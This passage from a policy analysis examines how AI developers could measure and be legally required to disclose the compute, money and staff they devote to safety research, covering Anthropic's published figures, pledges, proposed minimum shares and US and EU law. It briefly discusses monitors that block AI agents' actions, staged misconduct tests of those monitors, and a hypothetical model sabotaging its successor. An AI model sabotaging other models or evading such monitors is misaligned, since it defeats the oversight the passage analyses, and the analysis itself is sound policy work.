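- The limit should still work if companies adjust or relabel their activities to avoid it.
- Experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves models.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three aims. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety and for outside access to their models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities work escape the limit. They don't think it matters how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

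The table applies the same preference to some hard cases. A regulator would still have to look at the details of each project.

| Work | Benefit to safety | Other benefit | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to invent fewer facts | Fewer people act on false answers | A more accurate model | Capabilities |
| Training AI agents to follow instructions closely | Fewer unwanted actions | Agents complete more tasks | Capabilities |
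| Studying how a model works internally | May reveal hidden aims | May suggest better training methods | Safety, unless the findings help to train more able models |
| Testing whether a model could help to make weapons | Warns the developer before release | The test questions could become training material | Safety, if the developer keeps them out of training |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Less misuse | Reassures business customers | Safety, because the model is easier to sell but no more able |
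| Running filters that check customers' requests for misuse | Less misuse | Lets the company sell the model more widely | A running cost, on its own line |

Work that does not improve models is not necessarily safety research. In the example by Larsen and Dean, 4 per cent of compute goes to research with little effect on capabilities, but that category could include product design. A report on safety therefore needs a separate line for safety research.

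A strict definition also understates the effort of a company whose safety work overlaps with its other research. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, with 4 for work that only improves safety, 10 for mixed work and 86 for capabilities alone. Its safety share is 4 per cent under a strict definition and 14 per cent if the mixed work counts. If the law required both figures, readers could see how much the share depends on the mixed work, as they can with a charity's leaflets when its return lists joint costs.

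Ignoring small uses of compute makes sense when the aim is to limit compute, but it would distort a report on spending. Ten researchers working on theory may use hardly any compute and still account for a large part of a company's safety effort.

### Anthropic's 6 and 12 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of its own safety share. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is performed by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

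Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, during one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development and about 12 per cent of its compute for AI-led research. Anthropic called these estimates conservative.

The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they should not be added together or treated as the ends of a range. The 6 per cent is a share of all the compute Anthropic used for research that week, and the 12 per cent is a share of the compute used for AI-led research. If Anthropic used 100 units for research, 20 of them for AI-led research, safety work would have used 6 units, including 2.4 of those 20. The remaining 3.6 units of safety work would have been 4.5 per cent of the other 80.

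Some press reports misstated what the percentages measured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring. The figures were shares of research compute rather than all compute, and covered safety work in general rather than only monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July but describes the 12 per cent as the share of research compute that AI-led research used.

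These errors can be large. If research takes 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute, as its accounts roughly suggest, then 6 per cent of research compute is only about 4 per cent of the total. A disclosure law could prevent much of this confusion by requiring companies to publish quantities as well as percentages.

Anthropic itself chose the week, the definition and the method. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data so they can monitor these figures. It also encouraged other developers to publish comparable figures, but acknowledged that the industry has no standard method.

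### From a percentage to dollars

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $356 million. This estimate is rough because Anthropic did not intend the two figures to be multiplied.

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|
| The week was typical of the half-year | It fell in July, after the half-year had ended, and a large training run can change the share from week to week |
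| The whole $5.93 billion paid for research | It includes internal use, such as office work. If research cost $4.5 billion, the estimate would be $270 million |
| The journalists' estimate for free access to Claude is right | If free access had cost nothing, the total would be $6.57 billion and the estimate $394 million |
| Compute for safety cost as much per unit as other compute | Safety researchers might use older, cheaper chips, or expensive short-term capacity |
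| Anthropic drew the line around safety in the right place | Each percentage point changes the estimate by $59 million |

Even if this figure were exact, it would cover only compute and leave out the pay of safety researchers, grants to outside groups, and sales lost when the company delays a model. The $356 million gives an idea of scale, but it would be too uncertain to show whether spending had risen by 10% the following year.

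### What outsiders can count at other developers

The available evidence for other developers is more indirect. For a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint in March 2026, a columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people worked on safety. When they declined to answer, the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 full-time safety staff at the four companies. The companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 per cent of the total.

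Glass.ai used a broad definition that covered security and users' mental health as well as the control of AI. It also counted temporary fellows and participants in schemes that pay outsiders to find bugs. But it could miss employees who say little about their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, and again declined to provide their own. Anthropic objected that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose main job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. xAI did not reply.

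Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a count of full-time safety staff omits an engineer who spends half the week on safety. The company could have avoided this problem by publishing the number of full-time equivalents, which counts two such engineers as one person. The companies' silence is weak evidence for the columnist's suggestion that safety may matter less to them than they claim, because companies also keep staff numbers private for commercial reasons.

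Another outside measure is the share of a company's published research that is about safety. *safety blogs* describes an analysis of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety. An accompanying LessWrong post, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, reports a clear downward trend at Anthropic and suggests that its recent output might rank equally with OpenAI's.

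The LessWrong post also offers an innocent explanation, that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more. If a company publishes 10 safety papers and 10 others one year, then 10 safety papers and 30 others the next, the safety share falls from 50 to 25 per cent without any reduction in safety research. A paper's title also does not show whether the work took one person a week or fifty people a year.

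### Money, compute or staff

The same research can look very different when measured by money, compute or staff numbers. Suppose a company has two teams, and each researcher costs $1 million a year. The safety team has 20 researchers, who study theory and use $2 million of compute. The capabilities team has 5, who run large experiments that use $40 million of compute.

| Measure | Safety | Capabilities | Safety share |
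|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Compute | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| Total cost | $22 million | $45 million | 33% |

Money is the only measure that combines researchers, chips and outside grants, which compute and staff numbers can't do. But spending figures change with the price of chips and the value of the shares that employees receive as pay, and a company must divide the cost of anyone who works on both safety and capabilities. Compute is easier to check against physical evidence, but Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise. Staff numbers are easy to understand, but they become less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today.

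A law could require companies to report the staff, computing power and money they devote to safety. A company that wanted to exaggerate its safety effort would then have to distort its payroll, computing logs and accounts consistently. Readers could also see whether a low share of computing power reflects neglect or a preference for research that needs little of it.

### Pledges and minimum shares

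The best-known pledge on safety spending came from OpenAI in 2023, when it formed a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI much smarter than humans. According to Gan, the pledge was 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. Mint describes it less exactly as 20 per cent of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left.

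The difference in wording matters because the pledge covered a fixed amount of compute and OpenAI was growing fast. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by 2023, it owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If it used 500 units in the fourth year, it could have kept its promise by giving the team 1 per cent of that year's compute.

Gan also cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 per cent is not directly comparable with this target, because the target is a share of spending and "ethical use" covers more than reducing the danger from powerful models.

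In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed legally requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their total compute to serve outside customers and eventually at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it. Anthropic's compute for safety research, at 6 per cent of its research compute or about 4 per cent of its total, would fall slightly short of that starting level.

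The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so it proposes counting work towards the minimum if the company publishes the results and code, with exceptions for details such as a model's design. Companies could also give the compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. If an experiment costs $10 million and produces an improvement worth $12 million to each of five competing companies, the company that pays gains $2 million while the other four gain $12 million each. That company would do better to run such experiments in secret with its other compute.

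Compulsory publication might lead researchers to avoid testing safety methods on the company's most advanced systems, for fear of revealing how they work. The research would then be less relevant to the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more, case by case. Even so, when it modelled the effects of its minimums, it assumed that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5 per cent of all compute to capabilities research. Effective capabilities research would then be twice the nominal 5 per cent.

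The AI Futures Project calculates that a fixed share would slow development mostly while models are still relatively weak, although slowing down is more valuable later. A fixed share also gives a company no reason to respond to particular warnings. If a company caught a model trying to sabotage its successor, it would need to withdraw that model, but it could meet the 25 per cent minimum without doing so.

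### Whether customers or research should give up compute

A developer that devotes a larger share of its compute to safety research must take that compute from customers or from capabilities research. Gan compares these options in a model of one developer, which starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capabilities research, 45 per cent serving customers and 5 per cent in safety research. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from then on. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late any advance arrives.

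Suppose the developer doubles its safety share to 10 per cent. If the extra 5 points come from customers' compute, customers lose a ninth of it, but capabilities advance on schedule. If the points come from capabilities research, that research slows by about 5 per cent, assuming that its speed varies with the square root of its compute (√(45 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.95). Safety researchers then have more time before each advance, but the company also runs dangerous models for longer, and customers wait longer for better models.

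The better source of compute for extra safety work depends on what happens to the research compute after development finishes. In the baseline, the compute should come from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of the total, because they would then lose a lot from a delay. If they inherited all the research compute, their share would rise from 45 to 95 per cent, so it should come from them. If they inherited none, capabilities research should contribute. Anthropic has warned investors that it may hold leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, so it might not be able to transfer all its research compute to customers. The case for taking compute from capabilities research is also stronger when research has a large share, because a cut then causes less delay.

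Gan also finds that a developer should spend more on safety at the start, relative to what it spends on customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. With that timing, and if customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

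These results depend on strong assumptions. The starting figure of 75 per cent is a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, though starting from 25 per cent gives a similar pattern, with a fall to 14 per cent. The model represents competition only as a deadline, which prevents any advance from being delayed by more than 12 months. It also assumes that the danger ends once development finishes. Safety knowledge in the model grows with the share of compute that safety research gets, not the total amount, so a company that doubles its compute but keeps the share at 5 per cent learns no faster. If safety researchers do learn more from more chips, keeping the share constant would do more for safety than the model estimates.

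The model is most useful to a disclosure regime as a reason to publish the full split of compute between safety, capabilities research and serving customers. If the safety share rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the consequences depend on whether the extra compute came from customers or from capabilities research, and readers cannot tell which from the safety share alone.

### Whether companies would chase the ratio

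When outsiders judged charities by a single ratio, some charities reclassified administrative costs, and others may have cut spending they needed. AI developers could face the same temptation if they published the share of their spending that goes to safety.

Relabelling would be the easiest way to inflate a reported safety share. A developer that uses 66 units of compute for research, 4 of them for safety, has a safety share of about 6 per cent. If it relabels 6 units of mixed work as safety, the share rises to 15 per cent. Larsen and Dean warn that such misclassification can happen without explicit deception, and recommend that companies state that they have not done it. A developer could also run safety experiments on far more chips than the experiments need. Conversely, if a team found a way to run the same safety tests with a tenth of the compute, the developer's share would fall even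 though its research had become more efficient.

The comparison with charities is inexact because pressure for low overhead discouraged useful spending, while pressure for a high safety share would encourage it. The likely harms are waste and neglect of safety work that needs people more than chips. An auditor can also examine a few large developers much more closely than the tax authority can examine hundreds of thousands of charities. The risk would grow if a law or rating organisation set a pass mark, as it did for charities near a star threshold.

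Companies would have less reason to chase a high spending share if they also published measures of results. Anthropic's September figures include some possible measures. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists how much of its AI agents' activity the company monitors, how long reviews take and how often the monitors flag something. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers.

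A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most misconduct. Staged tests would help to show which. For example, outside evaluators could secretly arrange 200 harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. Readers would have good reason to trust a low rate if the monitor caught 190 of them, but not if it caught 60.

| Measure of results | What it adds to a spending figure | How it could mislead |
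|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' actions that the company monitors | Whether safety systems cover the company's real work | A weak monitor can cover everything |
| Share of staged misconduct that monitors catch | Whether the monitors work | The staged cases may be too easy |
| Time from an alarm to a human review | Whether anyone could step in before harm occurs | Reviewers may hurry |
| Serious incidents and their causes | Harm that the spending failed to prevent | Careful companies find and report more |
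| Outside experts' verdict on published safety research | Whether the research was any good | Experts may favour work that is easy to publish |

A developer that reported a 15 per cent safety share but caught only 30 per cent of staged misconduct would have to explain what the money had achieved. One that caught 95 per cent with a 5 per cent share could answer critics of its spending well, at least on monitoring. Neither result would show whether a future, more capable model would be safe, which much safety research is meant to find out.

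The AI Futures Project would prefer regulators to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each company, and the law would cap a weighted average of their estimates. A company could get credit for withdrawing a dangerous model or choosing a slower but safer design, which a spending share may not reflect. But nobody can check these estimates against past catastrophes of the same kind, and companies would press the assessors for lower numbers. The AI Futures Project also thinks limits on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to fund long-term safety research, which a spending figure can at least make visible.

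## Putting the duty into law

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to publish how they divide their compute or what they spend on safety research. A legislature could require these disclosures through securities law, company law or a statute on AI. Consumer-protection law is a weaker option because it can punish false claims but cannot force a company to publish the figures.

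| Route | Whom it reaches | What it can demand | Is the result public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Companies with listed shares or enough shareholders | Audited accounts and other facts that matter to investors | Yes | Fines, investors' lawsuits, and prison for deliberate fraud |
| Company law in the UK and EU | Limited companies registered there, including private ones | Accounts, and other subjects that legislators add, such as emissions | Mostly, though small companies publish less | In the UK, £150 to £1,500 for a private company's late accounts. Directors can also face prosecution |
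| AI statutes | Developers above a set level of compute, revenue or spending | Whatever the statute specifies | Partly | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, in the EU |
| US consumer-protection law | Companies that make claims to customers | Nothing, but claims must not mislead | Only what the company chose to publish | Usually an order to stop and sometimes refunds, with fines for breaking the order |

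Company law is less useful in the United States than in Europe because it is set by individual states, and Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, does not make private companies publish accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Delaware requires such companies to tell their shareholders at least every two years how they have pursued that purpose, but lets them keep the statement private. The state could require them to publish these statements and include figures on safety, though a developer could avoid the requirement by reincorporating in another state.

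### What current AI laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. About every three months, they send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot read these summaries.

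SB 53 uses compute only as a threshold. A developer must work out whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations but does not have to publish the number. It also does not have to report its total compute, the share that goes to safety research or its safety spending.

SB 53 could still make voluntary figures enforceable. It bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that 20 per cent of research compute goes to safety might well break that rule. The law also penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. If a company's framework promised regular audited figures on compute, as Larsen and Dean suggest, the company would have to publish them until it changed the framework and publicly explained why. But the law gives companies no reason to make such a promise.

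Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute about every half-hour.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), adopts the thresholds and most of the duties in California's SB 53. It also requires large developers to name their main owners and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Like SB 53, it requires no figures on compute use or safety spending.

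The RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's financial regulator consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office might therefore be able to demand compute figures without a new statute. Developers could argue in court that the act's examples, such as information after a serious incident, imply a narrower power.

The European Union requires more information about compute but makes less of it public. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation on each new model, including the computation used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. Developers provide this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model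 reaching 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the act presumes systemic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* contrasts this reporting to regulators with California's public reports.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a standard way to comply with the act. Its documentation form has entries for training compute and energy. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should make sure that those responsible for systemic risks have appropriate staff, money and compute. The chapter does not set a minimum share of resources for this work or require companies to publish the amounts. The compute figures required by the act cover the training of individual models, so they cannot show how a company divides its total compute between safety, other research and customers.

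### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, the US government proposed a rule that would have required regular compute reports from developers of the most powerful AI models and owners of large computing clusters. They would have reported their development work, cybersecurity and safety test results to the government, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

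The rule would have required companies to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. It also covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The reports would have been confidential, because the aim was to inform the government about technology important to national defence. They would have revealed large clusters and training plans but not how a company divided its compute.

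The proposal carried out an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. A new president can cancel an executive order in a day, without the act of Congress needed to repeal a statute.

### Federal bills and company proposals in 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the year's main federal bill, would cover companies based partly on their spending but would not require them to publish it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives in July. Its main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A higher tier applies to developers with more than $5 billion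 in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The bill counts this spending whether a company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years, which removes one way to stay below the threshold. But it combines training, security and evaluation in one total, so even a regulator who saw the figure could not calculate how much went to safety. The annual statement companies would file covers their names, offices, owners and contacts, but not their compute or spending.

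Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its safety framework, and would have to publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Developers in the higher tier would also need a government-licensed reviewer, who would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

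The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on transparency about catastrophic AI risks, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws this clause targets. Congress could therefore leave compute figures out of its own law while making it harder for any state to require them.

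The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Those duties could include compute figures, since AI-led research uses compute. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

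Other proposals contain elements that a compute law could borrow:

- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before release, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026).
- Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters would make executives sign safety and compliance statements every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it is a framework, not yet an introduced bill.
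- A draft from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes a section that applies its reporting rules on AI and jobs to companies whose shares do not trade publicly.

AI companies have made proposals too. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic (2026) published its own framework the same month. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or they spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would report on risks at least every six months and certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue.

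Under Anthropic's proposal, outside evaluators could generally publish their criticisms but would have to keep details such as a model's architecture, size or cost confidential, which might include the cost of a training run. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has since turned the proposal into an early, private draft bill and shared it with members of Congress.

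### What investors would want to know

Securities law already requires listed companies to disclose much of what is material to investors. Under two Supreme Court decisions, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To judge whether a possible event is material, a company weighs its probability and the size of its effect. For example, a 2 per cent chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $200 million. That would matter greatly to a company that earns $300 million a year but much less to one that earns $100 billion.

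*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this test for AI risks. The plan is modelled on a 2023 SEC rule that makes companies report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies would report serious AI failures, such as a model mispricing loans, in the same way. Their annual reports would explain how they use AI, who oversees it and which suppliers they depend on.

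To show what investors were missing, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI announcements that American listed companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model rated about two-thirds of those with enough text as positive, and few dealt with safety. This suggests that companies announce good news about AI more readily than risks, although they may also have more deals than failures to announce.

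OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so these duties would not have applied to them. Strauss and colleagues therefore suggested that a company should have to register with the SEC once it raises a set amount privately, such as $1 billion, or reaches 250 shareholders. A fund set up to buy a company's shares currently counts as one shareholder, and they would count each of its investors instead. Anthropic has since listed, but OpenAI has not.

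A materiality test can still leave out information the public wants. Anthropic's compute for safety research cost about $356 million in the first half of 2026, on the rough estimate from its accounts. Halving that spending would have saved $178 million, or about 1 per cent of revenue. An investor might ignore or even welcome that cut, but someone worried about dangerous AI would want to know about it.

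Strauss and colleagues could reply that a serious accident might ruin a developer, which gives investors a reason to care about safety. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If an accident caused $5 trillion of damage and wiped out a company worth $500 billion, its shareholders would bear only a tenth of the loss. A law meant to protect the public should therefore list the required figures instead of leaving the company to decide whether investors would care.

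### The American climate rule

The SEC's attempt to require climate disclosure shows the limits of relying on investor protection. In 2022 the commission proposed that all listed companies report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. Some would also have had to report emissions from their suppliers and customers. After strong opposition, the commission dropped the supplier and customer requirement from its final rule in March 2024. The rule required only larger companies to report the other emissions, and only where the figures were material.

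States and business groups sued over even this version, arguing in part that the SEC had exceeded its powers. In April 2024 the commission suspended the rule during the case, before any company had to comply. In March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule. The appeals court paused the case in September 2025 until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence.

The mine-safety reports had a firmer legal basis because Congress required them by statute. If the SEC relied only on its general powers to issue a rule on compute or safety spending, the rule would face the same challenge as the climate rule, and a later commission could abandon it.

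### Action against false voluntary claims

Without a new statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use consumer-protection law to act against claims that mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a developer advertised that a third of its research budget went to safety when the true share was 5 per cent, the FTC could argue that the claim had misled customers who wanted a careful supplier. The case would be harder if the company had only said it "takes safety seriously", because nobody can measure that, or if it had broken a promise it had meant to keep.

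The FTC has already used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled in 2024 for $193,000 and had to warn some past subscribers about the service's limits. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, though a company that breaks a later order can face a fine. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws.

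Securities law also covers false claims to investors, including those made by private companies. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI. These cases discourage false figures, but they make silence the safest choice for a company unsure of its numbers. If companies had to report their figures using a standard definition, silence would no longer be the safest choice.

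### Compelled speech

A developer could argue that a disclosure law violates the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to state facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" must say that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that decision, the government may require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement has a reasonable purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not too burdensome. Disclosure laws that do not qualify for this leniency must pass stricter tests.

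The conflict-minerals case shows how a disclosure law can lose the more lenient treatment. The law that introduced the mine-safety reports also made companies investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state in SEC reports and on their websites that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued. In 2014 an appeals court struck down the requirement to make that statement but left the rest of the reporting duty in place, and in 2015 it confirmed its decision by two votes to one. It held that the *Zauderer* test applied only to advertising and similar sales information, and that the statement made companies condemn their own products.

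More recently, X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued over a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that the reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies give opinions on controversial subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.

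Laws that require numbers rather than descriptions may be easier to defend. In November 2025 the same appeals court considered two Californian climate laws that business groups had challenged. While the appeal continued, it blocked the law that made companies describe their financial risks from climate change, but refused to block the one that made them report their emissions. The court did not explain the difference in its order, so the order is weak evidence of how it would treat a compute law.

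The amounts of GPU-hours and dollars spent are facts, but deciding which work counts as safety research takes judgement. A developer could argue that a strict definition makes the company look careless by excluding valuable work. To answer this objection, legislators could describe each category neutrally, let the company publish its own figure and explanation beside the official one, and not require it to say whether its safety effort is adequate. They could also state in the law why the public needs the figures. These choices would make the law more likely to survive in court, but it could still be struck down, particularly if a court followed the conflict-minerals decision and limited *Zauderer* to advertising.

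### A specimen duty

The sample text below is for a federal statute, which can apply to private companies and is harder to abandon than an agency's rule. It draws on the four-step compute disclosure and adds figures for money and staff.

| Provision | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| A corporate group must file if it spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year or trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. | This covers private developers and AI laboratories inside large groups, and exempts most start-ups. | Both limits will go out of date, and companies can relabel research to stay below the first. |
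| It reports its GPU-hours, converted to a common chip, for serving customers, capabilities research, safety research, other work and idle time. | A safety share alone does not show whether customers or capabilities research gave up the compute. | Experts disagree about where capabilities research ends. |
| It reports its spending and full-time equivalent staff for safety research, with mixed work on a separate line. | Some safety research needs people more than chips. | Companies may chase a high figure instead of useful research. |
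| It files within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and the regulator publishes all reports together. | Companies already prepare quarterly figures, and nobody has to publish first. | A developer could race for four months before the figures revealed it. |
| The public sees the percentages, the growth in total compute since the first report, the safety figures, the method and the estimated error. | Percentages alone would hide growth in research. | Rivals may speed up when they see a competitor move compute into research. |
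| Only the regulator and auditor see job logs, chip counts and sites. The regulator rules on requests for secrecy and lists what it withholds. | A company cannot remove evidence merely because it is embarrassing. | One theft from the regulator could expose every developer's secrets. |
| The regulator appoints each auditor for five years and pays it from a levy on filers. The auditor samples jobs at random and checks totals against suppliers' records. | Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully under a system with random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. | Few people have the skills, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. |
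| The chief executive and the head of computing sign each report. Knowingly signing a false one is a crime. | Senior managers have a reason to check the figures. | Executives may avoid learning details that could incriminate them. |
| Deliberate falsehood or refusal to file costs up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Honest errors that a company corrects promptly cost nothing. | A $1 million fine is trivial for the largest developers. | A company could face an enormous fine over a disputed definition. |
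| The duty expires after five years unless Congress renews it after an independent evaluation. | Definitions will age, and Congress should see evidence before it continues the duty. | Opponents need only block the renewal. |

The maximum fine would deter deception only if the audit were likely enough to catch it. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion would face a fine of at most $1.2 billion. If it expects to gain $400 million from a false report, lying is unprofitable only if the chance of being fined is more than one in three. If the chance is one in four, Congress would have to raise the maximum fine above $1.6 billion or pay for a more thorough audit.
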